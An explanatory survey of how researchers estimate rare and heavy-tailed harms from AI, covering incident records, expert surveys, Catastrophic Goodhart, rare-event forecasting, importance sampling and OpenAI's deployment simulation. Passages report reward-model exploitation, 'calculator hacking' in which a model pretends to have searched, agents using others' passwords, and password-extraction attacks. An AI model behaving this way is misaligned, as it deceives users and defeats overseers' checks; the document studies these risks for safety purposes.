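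The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed its ratings of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5.

These ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring the distances between them, which a tail index depends on. About 1 incident in 150 has the top rating for direct financial harm. If each step from 1 to 5 multiplied the loss by 2, that share would imply an α of about 1.8. A factor of 3 would imply about 1.1, and a factor of 10 about 0.5. The top rating also has no upper limit, so it would not distinguish a very large loss from one a thousand times larger.

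Giudici and colleagues respect this limit by measuring the "concentration" of the ratings rather than treating them as amounts. Concentration is highest for environmental harms, which means that the incidents fall into a few rating levels, not that a few incidents cause most of the harm. Nearly all incidents have low ratings for environmental harm, so it also has the lowest severity scores in the analysis.

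Self-driving cars have better records, since American companies must report certain crashes. But these records also mostly grade the harm:

- *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reduces 2,295 reports to 1,477 separate crashes. It merges moderate, serious and fatal injuries into one class because there were so few of the worst ones. That is sensible for predicting injuries, but it removes the information that a tail estimate needs.
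- *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) grades damage to the vehicles as slight in 75.5% of crashes, moderate in 14% and severe in 2.8%, without giving repair costs.
- *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. Incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, which is evidence about the failure rate but not about severity.

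*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* covers 75 driving incidents from news reports, graded by their impact on national security. It counts 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe. The lowest two grades therefore hold 96% of the incidents, but this doesn't show that serious harm is rare, because the grades don't measure harm in general. Fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 are not graded severe. One of the three substantial incidents is a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

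### What the records leave out

News-based records can also misrepresent when incidents happen. For driving in California, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* finds almost no correlation (0.12) between monthly incidents in the news and the collisions that companies had to report. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to nearly zero, but incidents in the news-based record rose.

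Companies volunteer little information about AI harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, the company disclosed the type of risk involved in neither filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

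Missing incidents do not necessarily bias a tail estimate. If reporters miss small and large incidents equally often, α stays the same and only the sample shrinks. But larger harms probably attract more attention. If the chance that an incident enters the record rises in proportion to x^b, where x is its harm, then

recorded tail index = α − b

For example, if an incident that does 100 times the harm is ten times as likely to be recorded, b is 0.5, and a true α of 1.5 appears as 1. The bias disappears above the size at which every incident is recorded, but nobody knows that size for AI. Confidential settlements could bias the estimate the other way by hiding some of the largest losses.

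The estimated tail also depends on what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The total harm is the same either way, but a single record would add one enormous harm to the data instead of many smaller ones.

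### Evidence from insurers and experts

Insurers record losses in money, but they have little loss data specific to AI, because most of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 90%.

Trout and colleagues think that incidents are becoming rarer per use but that the worst ones are becoming more expensive. They estimate that incidents per unit of use fell about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although they call the underlying data noisy. Their evidence on severity is a series of examples. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in AI search results, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful death lawsuits, which they expect could settle for millions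 or tens of millions of dollars each.

The largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more frequent, so a rising maximum does not show that the tail is getting heavier. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year, which means there were about four times as many in 2025 as in 2023. By the first limit theorem, if the distribution stayed the same, the largest loss would typically grow by a factor of 4^(1/α), which is 2.5 for α = 1.5 and 3.5 for α = 1.1.

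The examples suggest a much bigger increase than that, but they are not a random sample, and nothing shows that the refund was the costliest AI failure of its year. Failures plausibly cost more as companies give AI systems more consequential work, which could raise every loss without changing α. Trout and colleagues write only that the losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the largest risks. Several of them work for insurers, which would sell the coverage they recommend.

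Experts can also estimate severity directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

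The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design weapons, was 21.5%. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, that average fell to 12%, but every risk remained at 5% or more.

These are high probabilities for extreme outcomes, but they do not give a tail index. They apply to the total harm from a category of risk over five years, not the harm from one failure. One level of harm also includes both a million deaths and the loss of all human life. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as the panel's beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

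The figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

### Cyber losses as a comparison

Data breaches are a useful comparison because they also involve software and researchers can measure each one by the number of records stolen. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose data were lost. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, found an even heavier tail, with an index that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. But Edwards,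 Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted a log-normal distribution to breach sizes and found no increase in them over a decade.

Even with years of data on a measured quantity, researchers disagreed about both the type of tail and the trend. They also had trouble estimating the largest possible breach. Wheatley and colleagues put it at about 200 million records and expected that limit to grow by half within five years. Yahoo later disclosed that a breach in 2013 had affected all three billion of its accounts.

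The financial cost of a breach may not be proportional to the number of records stolen. If the number of records has tail index α and the cost grows like that number to the power c, the tail index of the cost is α/c. With α = 0.7 and a cost that grows like the square root of the number of records, the tail index of the cost is 1.4, so the mean cost is finite. A tail index estimated from breach sizes therefore cannot be used directly for the cost of cyber losses, and still less for harm from AI.

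### Tails that researchers can sample

Researchers can collect far more data when they are measuring a model's output, because they can run the model as often as they like. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early example, a score called CLEVER that estimates how much an attacker must alter an image to change a classifier's answer.

Weng and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of an image, in batches, and measured how steeply the classifier's output changed at each copy. They kept the steepest value from each batch and fitted a distribution from the Weibull family to these maxima. They took the upper end of the fitted distribution as an estimate of the steepest possible change, and used this estimate to calculate the smallest alteration that could change the classifier's answer.

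*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a weakness in CLEVER. If a classifier rounds its inputs, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps in between. Random samples land on the flat parts, so CLEVER measures almost no slope and rates the classifier as very robust, even though a tiny change could push the image over a jump.

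Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a tail that arises when developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot learns to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. The reward model makes errors, which the chatbot could learn to exploit. Developers try to prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. They measure the distance between the new distribution of answers P and the original distribution Q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

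KL divergence = sum over all answers of P × ln(P/Q)

The score is the true value of an answer plus an error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original scores are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

To see why, suppose the chatbot behaves as before, except that it gives answers scoring above t with probability 1/t. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence when the original scores follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 2, and when they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

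| t | KL divergence, Pareto | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

If scores follow the power law, the penalty disappears as the chatbot shifts toward rarer and higher scores, but it does not if they follow the exponential, because such scores were originally far too improbable.

If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is thin-tailed, the average score can rise without limit while the answers get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors and the true value are independent and both thin-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

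Another method is to select answers that score above a very high threshold. If the error in the scores has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value and is independent of it, the selected answers are no better than average. By the principle of a single big jump, almost every very high score is then due to a large error.

The proof shows that such a chatbot exists but not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, which might still improve the answers. Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward.

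One study tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. It scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with the larger one. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve. For the chatbot's texts, the plot of Hill estimates never levelled off, giving no evidence of a power law.

The results for the larger model's scores on random tokens were less clear, with a Hill estimate of about 0.20 at the high end. Kwa and colleagues do not specify whether this is α or 1/α. An α of 0.20 would mean an extremely heavy tail, which does not fit their histogram of only slightly skewed scores. If 0.20 is 1/α, then α is 5, which is a fairly light power-law tail but still heavy enough for the theorem to apply. Adding a constant to every score also changes the Hill estimate, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary,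 so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was very unlikely to produce it. Using it for 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and result in a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original chatbot. The search found no way to exploit the reward model while keeping the KL divergence small.

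These tests measured the whole score, but the theorem is about the error within it. A thin-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but does not rule it out. The results also cover only two small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar theoretical conclusion by studying how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes under strong optimisation. They proved that, depending on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, pushing the measure higher can stop helping the goal or can harm it.

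## Predicting failures too rare to appear in tests

A tail index describes losses from failures that have already happened. Before a release, a developer may have no such losses to study, because the worst failures are too rare to occur in a test of reasonable size.

Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in a certain way once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing this, but a billion queries will produce it about 1,000 times.

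| Rate of the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 tests reveal it | Chance that a million tests reveal it | Occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | 10 |

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day. By the rule of three, testers would need to run about three million tests without seeing the behaviour to rule out a rate that high.

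A behaviour can be rare because few people write the query that triggers it, or because a common query triggers it only occasionally. The second can happen because language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

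### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both have produced only safe answers in testing, but if one has a 1% probability of eliciting an unsafe answer and the other has a one-in-a-billion probability, the first is much more likely to produce a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which no failures occurred. Their method has four steps.

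1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment. Read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

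The scores spread out probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. A probability of 10^−12 has a score of −3.32, 10^−6 scores −2.63 and 10^−3 scores −1.93, so each rise of 0.69 halves the exponent. The line is straight if the scores have an exponential tail, which is the simplest case in the Gumbel family of extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect an exponential tail, but it isn't guaranteed.

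In a simple example, the line passes through two measured points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
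|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using machine-written requests for hazardous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is log-normal.

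| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers a false sense of security. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

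Developers sometimes need to know the combined risk across all queries rather than the highest elicitation probability of any single query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces the behaviour. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

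In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, word for word, rather than sampling answers. This takes a single run of the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that used sampling, their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

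The researchers never forecast for a deployment more than about a thousand times the size of the test, because they needed to check their forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in any of their tests. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt to the model.

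### Why a forecast can be far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. For the highest score in the deployment, approximately,

forecast − actual score = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from which queries the test happens to include. With ten scores, it pushes forecasts up on average, because the top scores in a test tend to be rarer than the fitting procedure assumes. That may be why about two-thirds of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high.

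The curvature term is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail. The forecast is too high if the tail of the scores is thinner than an exponential, and too low if it is heavier.

The last term appears when the deployment includes a risky kind of query that the test lacks, and it always lowers the forecast. A better forecasting formula cannot remove this error. Suppose two models respond identically to common queries, but one of them fails badly on a kind that makes up one query in 100,000, or about ten in a deployment of a million. A test of 1,000 queries contains none of that kind 99% of the time, and the two models then have the same test results. Any method that uses only those results must give the same forecast for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one. Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell whether many kinds of query are missing from the test,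 but not to predict how a model will respond to them.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecasts on real prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that a public dataset marks as toxic. They forecast a mild behaviour, an answer that begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the result for 2,050 others. Either a heavy tail or kinds of prompt missing from the sample could cause such errors.

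They addressed this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, used the mock test to forecast the highest scores in the mock deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error.

In the main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, a program had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps. Training cut the squared error there by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform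 better. The typical error before squaring therefore fell by a factor of about 8 in the first experiment and about 4 in the second.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In a version of the password experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked changes that would make the forecast more accurate by raising the risk. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

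The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare kinds of input, so it cannot prepare a model for a kind nobody thought to include.

### Importance sampling

Testers can also make the rare behaviour happen more often and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more readily, and give each answer x a weight equal to its probability under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(x):

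P(behaviour) = average of p(x)/q(x) over all sampled answers, counting 0 for answers without the behaviour

Suppose the original model misbehaves once in a million answers and the altered one in 10% of answers. If the alteration makes every bad answer 100,000 times as likely, each gets a weight of 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will contain about 100 bad ones, and the estimate will be about 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need around 100 million answers for the same accuracy.

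This works badly if the altered model makes only some of the bad answers more likely. Suppose the original model can misbehave in two ways, each with a probability of one in two million, and the alteration raises only the first to 10%. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will then include only the first kind of misbehavior, and the estimate will be about half the true probability. About one run in 2,000 will include the second kind, which has a weight of 1, and the estimate will be about 1,000 times too high. The estimate is right on average but almost always too low, like the average loss calculated from a heavy-tailed record.

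In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage and present a method designed to limit it. They tested the method on small models and harmless events whose probabilities they could verify. For events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event in this range were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability.

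Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often models with up to about 14 billion parameters give harmful answers. They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked these estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities. Their method also requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

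The same technique works when the inputs are random but the model is deterministic. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave tiny models random strings of tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and always took the most likely next token. They then estimated how often each model would output a particular token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10^−9 and 10^−5, by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

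One method split the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, without searching for failures. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both approaches did better than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton still think methods of the second type are worth developing, because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They give the analogy of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. One can easily estimate the probability of a given number, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

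Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often turned up no examples and gave an estimate of zero, whereas recombining the model's internal states tended to give estimates that were too high. They argue that the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer overestimates, but someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

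### Splitting a tiny probability into larger ones

Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If a score measures how close an answer comes to the event, and L₁, L₂ and so on are rising thresholds up to the event itself, then

P(event) = P(score above L₁) × P(above L₂, given above L₁) × P(above L₃, given above L₂) × …

Eshra and colleagues used splitting in RareTrap, a method for estimating how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. In one run, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens.

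| Step | Share that gets this far |
|---|---|
| Prompts that lead to more than 878 tokens | 10% |
| Of those, more than 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| Of those, more than 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| Of those, at least 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

The product is 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000. At each step, the researchers took the 100 prompts with the longest answers and altered them slightly to make new ones, keeping an alteration only if the answer was still above the threshold. The run took 3,700 answers. The same number of unselected prompts would have produced about one answer of that length. The advantage grows for rarer events, since estimating a one-in-a-million probability would take about 5,500 answers.

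Eshra and colleagues had enough plain samples to check their average estimates in four cases, and the estimates agreed with the samples. The researchers make no claims about accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single answer. They start many answers to one prompt, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem most likely to turn out badly and drop some of the others. If a partial answer that represents 1% of the total probability is replaced by ten copies, each copy represents 0.1%. The final estimate is correct on average even if they misjudge which partial answers are likely to turn out badly, but misjudging makes it noisier.

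Splitting needs a score that rises as a model gets closer to the failure. Answer length is ideal because every answer of 20,000 tokens must first pass 10,000. But Yang and colleagues point out that many failures have no obvious halfway point. For example, an agent either deletes a company's important data or does not, and the agents that come closest to deleting it may look no different from the rest.

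Schwarzer and Niekum also object that importance sampling and splitting both deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous in itself if the failures are severe. The danger is small when only researchers read a chatbot's bad answers, but not when an agent can act on real computers. Forecasting from elicitation probabilities can avoid this, but it relies on a fitted line.

### Which inputs a probability refers to

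The probability that a model misbehaves means little unless the inputs are specified. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary, non-adversarial ways. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most dangerous rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen when many people ask for the same thing in different words.

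RareTrap draws its prompts from a highly artificial distribution. It generates strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second language model, and most of them make little sense. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, the estimated probability that Nemotron-Nano-9B would give an extremely long answer was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

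*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at OpenAI that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate how a model would behave in real use. The researchers cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic. OpenAI now uses such simulations alongside other tests in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

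The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For the behaviours where a comparison was possible, when a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was also harder to recognise as a test than conventional tests were. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

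But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It did better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real service, which they expect engineers can fix.

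Even with better software, the simulation would probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest including more conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias this introduces, which would be a form of importance sampling. This would still miss failures that arise from new abilities or tools if earlier users had no reason to write the messages that trigger those failures.

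The table lists the inputs behind each set of results.

| Work | Inputs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Machine-written requests | Giving hazardous information |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Attempts to extract a password; grid layouts; toxic prompts from real users | Leaking the password; poor navigation; starting with an offensive word |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Random strings of tokens | Predicting one chosen token |
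| Angell and colleagues | One fixed query at a time | Harmful, flattering or invented answers |
| Yang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | One fixed prompt at a time | A chosen event in the answer |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial 40-token prompts | Very long or repetitive answers |
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations with earlier models | 20 kinds of misbehaviour |

### Frequency without severity

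Nearly all of these methods measure how often a chosen behaviour occurs and, like an error rate, leave out how severe it is. Angell and colleagues, for instance, used a judge that rated answers to the harmful requests from 0 to 1, but they counted every rating of 0.75 or more simply as harmful.

RareTrap's token counts come closest to a measure of severity, and the thresholds in the Claude run give a rough picture of the tail. Between 878 and 1,719 tokens, the probability falls like a power law with a tail index α of about 3.4. Between 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, α is about 1.5, and from there to 20,000 it is about 1.2. The tail gets heavier at greater lengths in this one run with these artificial prompts. An estimate based on ordinary lengths would have made the longest answers look much rarer than they were.

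Testers could use splitting in the same way for money lost or records deleted if they had a safe simulation that measured the damage. They have no such simulation for most harms from AI, and a yes-or-no judgement about an answer cannot replace one.

These estimates also require someone to choose the behaviour in advance. OpenAI's simulation is a partial exception, because an automated audit searches the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. They aimed to detect misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. At 2.5 billion messages a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would happen about 75,000 times a day.

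## Unknown unknowns, or possibilities nobody has listed

An unknown unknown is a possibility that the people assessing a risk have not listed, so they have neither tested for it nor given it a probability.

Whether a possibility is an unknown unknown depends on who made the list and when. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophy book about unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. People can be unaware of a possibility because nobody has the concept, as when early industrialists had no idea of a global greenhouse effect, or because they have forgotten something familiar.

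The table compares an unknown unknown with other kinds of ignorance.

| What the assessors lack | Machine learning example |
|---|---|
| Experience of a rare case of a listed kind | Testers have listed "stop signs in odd places" but have never come across one on a toll booth arm |
| The probability of a listed event | Developers know that a chatbot might help someone make a bioweapon, but not how likely this is |
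| Something that other people know | A company's private logs show its coding agents using other people's passwords, but outside evaluators cannot see the logs |
| The possibility itself (an unknown unknown) | Before GPT-5.1, presumably no tester had imagined calculator hacking (faking a web search) |

Risk researchers such as Flage and Aven (2015), in *Emerging risk*, call something an "unknown known" if others know it but the assessors do not.

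Whether the last example was an unlisted possibility depends on how finely the list is divided. OpenAI's testers already checked whether models deceived users about tools, and calculator hacking could count as a form of that deception. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refining a list, which splits a listed possibility into finer ones, from expanding it, which adds a possibility incompatible with everything already on it. A tenant who has considered only whether the rent will rise expands the list when they realise the landlord might sell the flat.

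### Why "something else" has no usable probability

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among a list of outcomes. An outcome missing from the list gets no share, and evidence cannot give it one, because Bayes' rule (the standard way to update probabilities) only moves probability among listed outcomes. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes this as a universe that can only shrink as information arrives, although people often discover possibilities they had never thought of.

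Adding "something else" to a list of possible causes leaves room for those nobody has listed, but its probability is hard to revise when evidence arrives. Suppose a hospital's chatbot starts recommending wrong drug doses. Engineers think there is a 50% chance that a faulty software update is the cause and a 40% chance that an outdated drug database is, which leaves 10% for something else. To revise these probabilities in light of the errors, they multiply each one by a likelihood, the chance that this cause would produce these particular errors. They can estimate the likelihood as 1% for the software update and 2% for the database, but they can only guess it for "something else".

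| Guessed likelihood for "something else" | Its probability after seeing the errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 79% |

The severity of an unlisted failure is also unknown. A 1% chance of such a failure adds $10 to the expected harm if the failure would cost $1,000, and $10 million if it would cost $1 billion. The Good–Turing estimate does not solve this problem, because it applies only to the distribution that testers sampled and does not measure severity.

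Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a complete catch-all makes sense. To define "everything else", engineers would have to subtract the possibilities they have listed from the full set, which they do not have. But Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever people suspect they have left out. For example, a developer releasing a new type of agent can reasonably expect surprises without being able to describe one.

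Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to put numbers on such a catch-all. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, we can infer from them how likely the person thinks an unknown consequence is and how good or bad they expect it to be. For example, a hospital might pay extra to keep a familiar tool instead of adopting a new one. The extra amount could measure how much the hospital worries about surprises, but not whether the worry is justified.

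### What to believe once the list grows

Karni and Vierø's 2010 theory covers what happens after a person discovers a new possibility. Karni and Vierø build the list of possible states of the world from the person's possible actions and their consequences. Each state specifies what every action would lead to, so the number of states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of actions. A developer who can release a model or delay it, with profit and loss as the possible consequences, has 2² = 4 states to consider. If the developer realises that either action could also lead to a lawsuit, there are 3² = 9 states.

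From axioms about preferences, Karni and Vierø derive a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. In the general form that Steele and Stefánsson give, it applies to any two incompatible possibilities A and B that were already on the list with some probability:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

Suppose a developer gives a 60% probability that hackers caused a failure and 40% that a bug did, then thinks of a third cause and gives it 10%. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the other two to 54% and 36%, which keeps their ratio at 1.5. The rule gets its name because ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original figures if the third cause were ruled out. It does not determine how much probability the new cause should get.

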